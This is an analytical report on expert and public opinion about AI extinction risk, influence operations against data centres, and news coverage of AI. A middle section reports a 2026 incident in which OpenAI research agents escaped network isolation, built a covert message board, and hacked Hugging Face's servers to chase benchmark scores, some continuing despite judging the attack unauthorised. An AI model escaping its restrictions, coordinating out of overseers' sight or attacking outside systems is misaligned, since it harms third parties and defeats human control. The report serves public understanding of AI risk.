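The surveyed researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster development, 29% the current speed and 34% slower development. Extinction was not their main worry. While 83% saw substantial or extreme reason for concern about AI spreading false information such as deepfakes, 46% saw the same for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio reports that in a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. American adults rank these risks in a similar order, with deepfakes near the top and extinction near the bottom.

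*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds. In late 2025, the 272 participants gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical safeguards, five risks remained above 10%. The study's examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A wave of cybercrime could cause losses that large without killing anyone, so these answers provide little evidence about extinction.

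The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The sample is small, and the researchers had read the same alarming news as everyone else that autumn.

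The gap between expert and public opinion counts against the idea that the public simply learned its worry from experts. In a 2025 report by Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. If people had adopted the typical expert's view, they would be more optimistic about AI. They may have listened mainly to the worried experts, or may worry about things that affect experts less, such as losing a job.

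#### Whether worried people choose the field

Critics fairly object that agreement among AI safety researchers is no surprise, because people who already fear AI go into the field. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams were over-represented, as Palisade acknowledges. One of the 12, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

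The objection has less force against the AI Impacts surveys, which draw on everyone who publishes in the main venues, but the people who reply may still differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups took part at similar rates, but they could not compare respondents' opinions with those of people who never answered. In the 2024 survey, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question put the chance at 10% or higher. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from about 4%, if all those who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, to over 90%, if they would all have given 10% or more. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out.

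Selection can also work the other way. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that people who choose a career building AI may be inclined to think it is safe. Someone convinced that advanced AI will kill everyone has a good reason to work on something else. The AI Impacts survey probably also under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

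Selection is an unlikely explanation for the views of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, because both became alarmed only after decades of making AI more capable.

### Recent estimates by named experts

Many well-known researchers gave estimates of the risk in September 2026. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), collects three other estimates, and SMARTmania reports Neel Nanda's. The lowest figure in the table comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the subject that lists estimates from under 0.01% to 99.9%.

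| Expert | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Under 0.01% | "Doom", with no period given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction, with no period given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, with no period given |
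| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These numbers should not be averaged. Irving's and Williams' estimates differ by 20 points, but Williams assumed that nobody would slow down and allowed only three years. Each number reflects how convincing one person finds a set of arguments. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* makes the related point that researchers can use "10%" as shorthand for great uncertainty, while most people hear it as they would an aircraft engineer's odds of a crash.

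Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend and joined its board in September, warned mainly about humans losing control of AI. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. A takeover would leave humans without power but not necessarily kill them, though Christiano has said that most people could die.

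### Why other experts disagree

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction are not falsifiable. She told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that otherwise they resemble religious arguments. No evidence can disprove a forecast that gives no mechanism and no date. Researchers who expect extinction can answer that parts of their argument are testable, such as the prediction that AI systems will get around restrictions to reach a goal, but confirming one part would not confirm the rest.

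Many extinction scenarios involve an AI that designs a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts this mechanism. He compares making such a virus to building with Lego without the instructions, because the sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He says developing drugs would be easy if a good design were enough.

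Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, replies that an AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. That would solve the AI's lack of hands, but most of Xing's difficulties would remain, because the person might fail too. They disagree about how far intelligence can replace trial and error. Xing's obstacles will seem minor to someone who thinks a superintelligent AI could predict the results of most experiments, while someone who thinks biology has to be learned in the laboratory will expect the plot to fail, probably more than once and in ways that people would notice.

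LeCun doubts the starting point, and has long argued that today's language models understand the physical world poorly and that engineers can build guardrails into later systems. He also thinks that being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate. Bostrom's argument does not require that desire, since a machine might seek power only as a means to another goal. LeCun's case therefore depends mostly on whether the guardrails would work.

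The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that businesses and governments take decades to adopt a powerful technology, which leaves time to notice problems and fix them. On this view, an AI's abilities in a laboratory matter less than the power people give it. Their argument would be weaker if people adopted AI agents rapidly, or if an AI took access nobody had given it.

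Skilled forecasters have also tended to be less worried than AI specialists. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The superforecasters' record is a good reason to listen to them, though it comes from questions about events only a few years ahead. The tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, and AI has since improved much faster than most forecasters expected.

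### The Hugging Face incident

The events of July 2026 tested one of the experts' claims, that AI systems would get around restrictions to reach a goal. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they found ways to get online and to leave messages on a shared internal system, which became an unplanned message board. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not realise what it meant. Their repairs wiped the message board, but testing resumed and the agents had rebuilt it by July 8.

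The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could break into software, and the models ran with weaker safeguards than the company uses for public products. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and almost all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for answers on outside services and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Most of them already had the answer but believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but the group carried on.

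Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company announced its involvement two days later. That order makes it very unlikely that OpenAI staged the incident for publicity. SMARTmania reports that METR and Redwood, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

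#### How far it resembled the warnings

The incident matches Wiener's warning well. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' skill, but its training rewarded high scores, and the agents pursued the score. The incident also fits part of Bostrom's argument, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information that might help the group later.

The Hugging Face incident differs from an extinction scenario in important ways. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. The agents often got in one another's way, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they wanted to harm anyone or to keep running. Hugging Face found that they had reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, but saw no sign that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI's staff stopped the agents once they noticed. A sceptic could reasonably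 call the incident a badly supervised test of hacking tools, though OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

How much an incident like this should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it would be if the worried experts were wrong. Suppose a person gives the experts' account of AI a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that such an incident had an 80% chance of happening by 2026 if the experts were right and a 40% chance if they were wrong. The incident is twice as likely if they are right, so the odds double to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. Someone who thought the incident was almost impossible unless the experts were right should change their mind much more, and someone who expected careless companies to have such accidents anyway should hardly change it.

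### Pacing the Frontier

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that AI then advances faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not demand an immediate slowdown or pause.

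News reports give different numbers of signers because people kept signing. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signers on July 28, the day the letter came out, 267 of them anonymous. An early version of the letter's page showed 1,171. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by August 2.

Almost half of the first people to sign the open letter worked at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. These are small minorities, but the staff totals include salespeople and recruiters, and the signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement, since an employee may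 dislike open letters or never have seen this one.

The signers disagreed about the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" that the world had to slow down to survive. A colleague who signed as Vie McCoy opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording far too mild for a technology that might destroy civilisation. The vague wording won more signatures, but it means that a signature is not evidence that the signer thought extinction was likely.

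Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so it was not a revolt against the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. The incident alone did not produce the letter either, since Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI work, as Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

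### Whether people changed their minds

Politicians offer the clearest evidence that people were responding to events and experts, because some of them gave their reasons. On August 4, Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, cited both the escaped agents and the letter in a statement calling for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, state legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to agree among themselves on a pace that outsiders could verify. At a later Senate hearing on rogue AI, Republican Senator Josh Hawley displayed a slide about Hugging Face. Voters had hardly been asking for a pacing agreement, so the legislators were probably not just following them.

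The evidence on the wider public is mostly about salience. Mowshowitz reports that in September the pollster David Shor found the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. The jump followed Coxon's resignation, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the incident alone had not been enough to cause it.

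Much of the belief also predated the incident. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in the Yahoo/YouGov survey of October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. The incident also cannot explain the rise in opposition to data centres, because Annenberg finished its second round of interviews on July 19, two days before OpenAI revealed its part in the incident.

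Those who think people are responding to reality can point to other events that would explain these changes. General concern in Pew's surveys rose when ChatGPT gave millions of people their first experience of a capable AI. Opposition to data centres grew as companies proposed more of them and electricity prices rose. A homeowner can object to a higher bill without having heard of Hugging Face, Hinton or any AI safety group. Having so many events to point to makes the explanation more plausible but also harder to test, because something real about AI happens every month and could be matched to almost any rise in a poll.

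#### People who never heard of the events

Many Americans probably could not describe the Hugging Face incident, but they may still have reacted to it indirectly. A voter might hear a senator say that AI has escaped its makers' control, or a friend repeat that the people building AI are afraid of it, without ever learning which company was involved. Most people learn about climate change or vaccines in the same way. But their reaction then depends on whoever passes the message on, and that person may exaggerate a true report.

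There is a little direct evidence of how people respond to hearing the experts' case in full. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard, followed by a conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 33% raised their estimate of the risk and 7% lowered it. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

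That fits the idea that warnings persuade newcomers, but the audience was far from typical, with a median risk estimate of about 50% before Soares spoke. There was no comparison group, Soares was testing the effect of his own talk, and some listeners may have given the answer they thought he wanted. The newcomers also heard the case from one of its most committed advocates, and an hour with Xing or LeCun might have moved them just as far in the other direction.

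## Whether foreign operations reached or persuaded anyone

A post from a foreign-run fake account can change American policy on AI only if real Americans see it, some of them change their minds, and some of those then act, perhaps by voting or speaking at a hearing. OpenAI and X have shown that Chinese operators published posts against data centres, but there is little evidence that many Americans saw them, and nobody has measured whether they persuaded anyone.

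### How far the posts spread

Investigators can rarely tell whether a live operation is changing minds, because that would take repeated polls of the people it reached. They can more easily see where its content travels, so *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) sorts operations into six categories by how far their content has spread. Content breaks out when real people carry it from the community where the operators planted it into a new one.

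| Category | Spread of the operation's content |
|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no breakout |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several platforms without it |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakout on more than one |
| Four | Mainstream media report or reproduce it |
| Five | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person repeats it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

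In 2017, for example, an operation in Poland produced 15,000 tweets within minutes, but they didn't catch on and the activity stopped within hours. Nimmo put the operation in Category One. Spamouflage, the Chinese network that later attacked rare-earth companies, had hundreds of accounts on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted to its posts, so he put it in Category Two. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, reached Category Four when the Los Angeles Times embedded its tweets in an article about Starbucks.

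OpenAI put its "Tech and Tariffs" cluster in Category One. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the two clusters were rated 1 and 2, so "Data Center Bandwagon" must be in Category Two. Since OpenAI found no meaningful breakout, the higher rating probably means only that the operators used more than one platform. Nimmo now works for OpenAI and wrote its report, so the ratings are not independent.

A high category does not mean that an operation worked. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston over an Islamic centre and invited one side to bring guns, which put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters turned up, and nobody was hurt.

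### Who saw the posts

Darren Linvill of Clemson University looked for the 200 accounts that X had announced and identified at least 59 of them, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). Nobody had liked, shared or answered the posts from those 59 accounts. The accounts behind the 90 "capacityauction" posts had each posted two or three times in January 2026 before X suspended them.

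Linvill concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts. That may be slightly too strong, since people can read a post without reacting to it, and the other 140 or so accounts may have reached more people. But X's announcement that it had found the campaign had 3.2 million views when Stan wrote about it, and the 90 posts would have had to average more than 35,000 views to match that. Most Americans who came across the campaign therefore probably learned of it from X's announcement or the news, with a warning that it was Chinese propaganda. Axios reported that such propaganda appeared to have "infiltrated American circles", although Linvill's check found almost no sign of an audience.

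Foreign operations often attract little engagement. Of the 705,864 tweets from the Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 midterms, 592,333, or 84%, got no likes, though the most successful drew 31,303 engagements. DiResta draws the general lesson that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes a similar pattern on X between 2024 and 2026. The typical fake account that posted pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts did much better, with tens of thousands of followers, but the company reports no such group among pro-Chinese accounts.

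Graphika, a company that analyses social media, followed the wider argument about data centres on Facebook, Bluesky, TikTok and other platforms for a year. Its analyst Dina Sadek says in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that "domestic US actors are leading" the opposition online. The two exceptions she named were a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a set of Facebook pages like the Bangladeshi ones that Alethea described. In Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), Linvill says that Chinese bots were not posting much about data centres.

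### Whether exposure changes minds

The best evidence on persuasion comes from research on the Russian accounts that targeted Americans around the 2016 election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users. YouGov interviewed these users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these users followed and identified the Russian accounts using Twitter's lists.

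In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Most respondents had fewer than four, because 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, and most of them would have voted for Donald Trump anyway.

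Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, their ideology or how far apart they thought the candidates were. Because a study can miss a real effect, they also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out effects above 0.2 standard deviations, a size usually considered small. They estimated that exposure changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

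The study has limits. The researchers knew which posts had appeared in a feed but not which ones people had read, and exposure was not random. They studied only Twitter, so their results do not cover Facebook or the Russian theft and release of Democratic emails.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, used YouGov's October and November 2017 surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. They compared 44 people who first interacted with a Russian account between the surveys with 1,106 who never had. They found no significant effect on any of six outcomes, including hostility to the other party and the number of political accounts people followed.

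With only 44 people in one group, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so this one could easily have missed a modest effect. Bail and colleagues also looked at a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, in which 213 people had interacted with the accounts. They again detected no effect, but for that period they could measure only how liberal or conservative people called themselves, which rarely changes much.

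*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, a later study of the 2016 election, notes that people who were already polarised were more likely to see the Russian posts, which distorts any estimate of the posts' effect. It also cites a working paper in which Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after Russian accounts contacted them. The working paper describes a correlation, so the users might have changed anyway.

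These results may also understate how much foreign posts could affect opinion on data centres. Party loyalty keeps most people's votes stable, but few Americans had a settled view of data centres at the start of 2026, and 30% of Annenberg's respondents chose "neither" that spring. Bail and colleagues also could not test salience, and an operation that persuaded nobody might still make more people think about electricity bills.

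Foreign material can persuade people who watch it. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. They randomly assigned participants to feeds with videos by pro-China influencers, feeds with Chinese state media, or non-political videos. Each extra minute of influencer videos raised favourability towards China by about 0.1 on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of state media lowered it by about 0.05. The videos that lowered it most criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power.

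This backlash suggests that attacks on America are a poor way to make Americans like China. But a Chinese video about American electricity bills could make viewers dislike China more and still leave them worried about the bills. The experiment did not test this possibility. None of the videos, including the successful ones, affected whether people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government. The experiment also measured opinions straight after viewing, when any effect is probably strongest.

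### The timing of the rise in opposition

The foreign "capacityauction" posts date from January 2026, before the trackers that Lichtenberg cites show opinion on data centres turning in February and March. That order is consistent with the posts causing opposition, but they cannot explain the later rise in Annenberg's surveys, from 49% opposing a local data centre in spring to 61% by summer, unless they worked with a long delay. Annenberg's first round of interviews began on February 17, so anyone the posts had quickly won over was already among the 49%. The posts could have had a delayed effect if real people had kept passing them on, but this would have been a breakout, and OpenAI found no meaningful one.

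More than 230 organisations had demanded a moratorium in December 2025, before the posts appeared. Nimmo told CyberScoop that the debate "existed already" and that he had seen no signs of the operation succeeding.

Dates are less helpful for judging the effect of state media, because Chinese, Russian and Iranian outlets mentioned data centres throughout the first half of 2026. Their coverage may have strengthened the opposition or merely followed it. Researchers could test this by comparing people who saw the coverage with similar people who did not, but nobody appears to have done so for data centres.

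Comparing different polls does not help to date the rise. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) cites a Harvard/MIT poll in which only 32% opposed data centres in their area and 40% supported them. That result probably differs from Annenberg's because of wording or sampling.

WIRED reports that support for data centres was lower in the United States than in any of the 14 other countries that Public First surveyed. Foreign states targeting Americans could explain this, but so could Americans reacting to construction near their homes.

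The timing is clear evidence against foreign influence as a cause of general concern about AI. In Pew's surveys, that concern rose most in the months after ChatGPT came out, about three years before the known foreign posts against data centres.

### How large the effect could have been

A rough calculation can show whether the known operations were big enough to matter. Multiplying the share of adults they reached by the share of those adults who switched to opposing data centres gives the rise in opposition they could have caused. If they reached 20% of adults and one in ten of those switched, opposition would rise by 2 percentage points.

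The United States has about 265 million adults. Suppose, to be deliberately generous, that every view across all sources reached a different person, and that one in ten of those people switched to opposing data centres.

| Source | Assumed audience | Adults reached | Rise in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's 200 accounts | 3 posts each, 10,000 readers per post | 6 million | 0.2 points |
| Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media | 700 items, 50,000 American readers per item | 35 million | 1.3 points |
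| Foreign content farms | 50 Facebook pages, 400,000 American readers per page | 20 million | 0.8 points |
| Total | – | 61 million | 2.3 points |

Opposition rose by 12.5 points among the people Annenberg interviewed twice, so even these assumptions explain less than a fifth of the increase. If everyone who switched had also persuaded one other person to switch, the total would be 4.6 points, still little more than a third of the increase.

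The true figure is probably far lower. Eady and colleagues cite Twitter's count of 288 million views and 1.4 million direct interactions for the Russian accounts, or about 200 views per interaction. At that rate, a post with 10,000 readers would have drawn about 50 likes, shares or replies, but the accounts Linvill identified drew none. The assumed persuasion rate of one in ten is also high. Eady and colleagues cite research in which Facebook advertisements or campaign videos changed people's vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. Using that rate instead lowers the total to less than 0.2 points.

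The calculation covers only known operations and direct persuasion, and different assumptions would give a different limit. But if undetected operations persuaded one in ten of the people they reached, they would have needed to reach every adult in the country to account for the remaining 10 points.

Sam Lyman claims in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* that Beijing is magnifying anger in "what is otherwise an organic opposition movement". A small effect would still be consistent with that claim.

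### What these tests could miss

People who think foreign influence matters more than this can fairly object that outsiders see very little of it. X named none of the 200 accounts, and Linvill could check some of them only because Clemson keeps data from suspended accounts and X's screenshots happened to show a hashtag. Eady and colleagues relied on Twitter's list of Russian accounts, and nobody can repeat their study for data centres without a similar list. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that researchers have concentrated on detecting coordinated accounts, and that these accounts' effect on the spread of information remains "largely unexplored".

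Some foreign material reaches more people than the bots did. Incerti and colleagues found that 5% of TikTok videos by Chinese state media and about 10% of those by pro-China influencers had at least 2.5 million views, although such videos made up little of what users saw. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes "Indiana Life", a Facebook page run from Bangladesh with 44,000 followers, which repeatedly posted that data centres would harm the state. The article also quotes a user in Poland who exaggerated a real prediction by the head of the investment company BlackRock. Neither the page nor the user is evidence of a Chinese campaign.

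#### Local decisions

National polls are also a poor guide to decisions that a few people make. Fortune (2026) reports that commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a planned 9-gigawatt data centre despite crowds of protesters, but the investor Kevin O'Leary then halved the planned 40,000-acre site, citing "alarm surrounding this project". A foreign operation that brought a dozen extra people to such a protest would not show up in any national survey. The Houston rallies suggest that an operation could do this, since operators in Russia, some 5,500 miles away, got people onto the street.

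O'Leary and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum both blamed foreign influence for the opposition to data centres, but Fortune notes that neither offered concrete evidence. The posts that OpenAI and Linvill describe were about electricity prices, and neither OpenAI nor Linvill reports that the operators told anyone to attend a particular meeting. Investigators could check for this by looking for foreign accounts in the local Facebook groups where residents organise.

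The Breakout Scale would also miss an operation of this kind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations meant to make a message go viral, but not those meant to build relationships or become part of a community. CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* gives an example on Bluesky, where 19 accounts that spread Iranian narratives about the war had become deeply embedded in 15 communities.

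#### Campaigns run by AI agents

AI makes convincing fake accounts easier to run. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that operators in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to open networks of fake accounts and post on them with little human help. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, tagged journalists and politicians, and attracted nearly 80,000 followers. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) appears to describe the same network, which had 31 Instagram accounts. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) puts the Instagram accounts' combined following at about 79,400, an average of roughly 2,600 per account.

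That audience is much bigger than the data-centre bots had, but follower counts can be misleading. The Record reports that an earlier Iranian network had about 41,000 Instagram followers but got minimal engagement from real users. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Israeli company whose automated accounts posted AI-generated comments to make its main accounts look popular. Follower numbers also varied widely. A Russian network that invented a think tank and spent about $6,400 on advertising attracted only about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram.

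Every network in Meta's report used generative AI, but Meta could still find them by how the accounts behaved. Better content also does not guarantee an audience. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can help such campaigns produce more and better content but questions whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

The Iranian accounts posted memes against Republicans, and none of the reports mentions posts about AI or data centres. But the operators could still use the accounts' followers later. David Agranovich, who directs Meta's work against such threats, told reporters that operators often build credibility and relationships before introducing their political message. The Chinese team that OpenAI caught planned something similar on Facebook, but the accounts Linvill found on X lasted only two or three posts.

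## Whether news coverage changes how worried people are

News organisations reach far more people than the known Chinese accounts did, so they are more likely to influence what Americans think about AI. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI and the creative industries, calls the public panic "largely manufactured and sustained by the global media ecosystem". That can be true only if the coverage is alarming and alarming coverage affects how worried people are. Researchers have studied both points, though mostly with data from before 2026.

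### What the coverage contains

Optimistic New York Times articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one between January 1986 and May 2016, according to *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid readers rated each paragraph for optimism and marked the hopes and fears it expressed. The share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control more than tripled after the 1980s, but that trend rests on only 231 mentions in 30 years. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites a similar study, which found that five American newspapers covered AI mainly as a business and technology story between 2009 and 2018.

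After ChatGPT's release, news coverage of AI focused much more on harm, but extinction remained a small share of the harms reported. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI, published by national news sites in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the negative effects reported in each article. It found negative effects in 16,312 articles, and the researchers then used it to sort them into categories they had developed by hand using 1,060 examples.

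| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | Child abuse material, harassment | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

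The shares add up to more than 100% because an article could report several kinds of harm. Existential risk appeared in about one in 14 of the articles that reported harm, or one in 36 of all the AI articles. These figures are rough because GPT-4o put about 15% of the test examples in a plainly wrong category, and paywalls kept many articles out of the sample. A front-page story also counts the same as a short item.

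Right-leaning outlets brought up existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Yet in the United States it was liberals whose concern about extinction later rose. If people simply absorbed the fears in their usual news, conservatives should have become at least as worried.

American news is also often negative about other subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. Two AI models classified the tone of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects. In North America, 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But an even larger share of the North American articles on other subjects, 41%, was negative.

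North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to teach a lesson of caution. The gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much, since warning about AI usually makes an article's tone negative. The direct comparison with other subjects is better evidence that North American journalists were not singling AI out.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) found that the share of Wall Street Journal articles containing at least one term for AI and one for risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. This count can include irrelevant articles, such as one that mentions a chatbot and an unrelated financial crisis. Shen therefore grouped the articles into 18 topics by vocabulary, dropped four that rarely concerned harm from AI, and matched the rest to a standard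 list of AI risks. The topics matched the categories for privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and economic and environmental harm, but none matched the category for failures of AI systems themselves.

Coverage rose and fell with events, many of them government actions. Shen's measure of misinformation news peaked around the passage of the European Union's AI Act, US executive orders and state laws, and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments.

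These three recent samples end in September 2024, October 2024 and December 2025. Extinction almost certainly took up more of the news after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody appears to have measured the increase.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested what readers take from such stories by choosing at random who saw them. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

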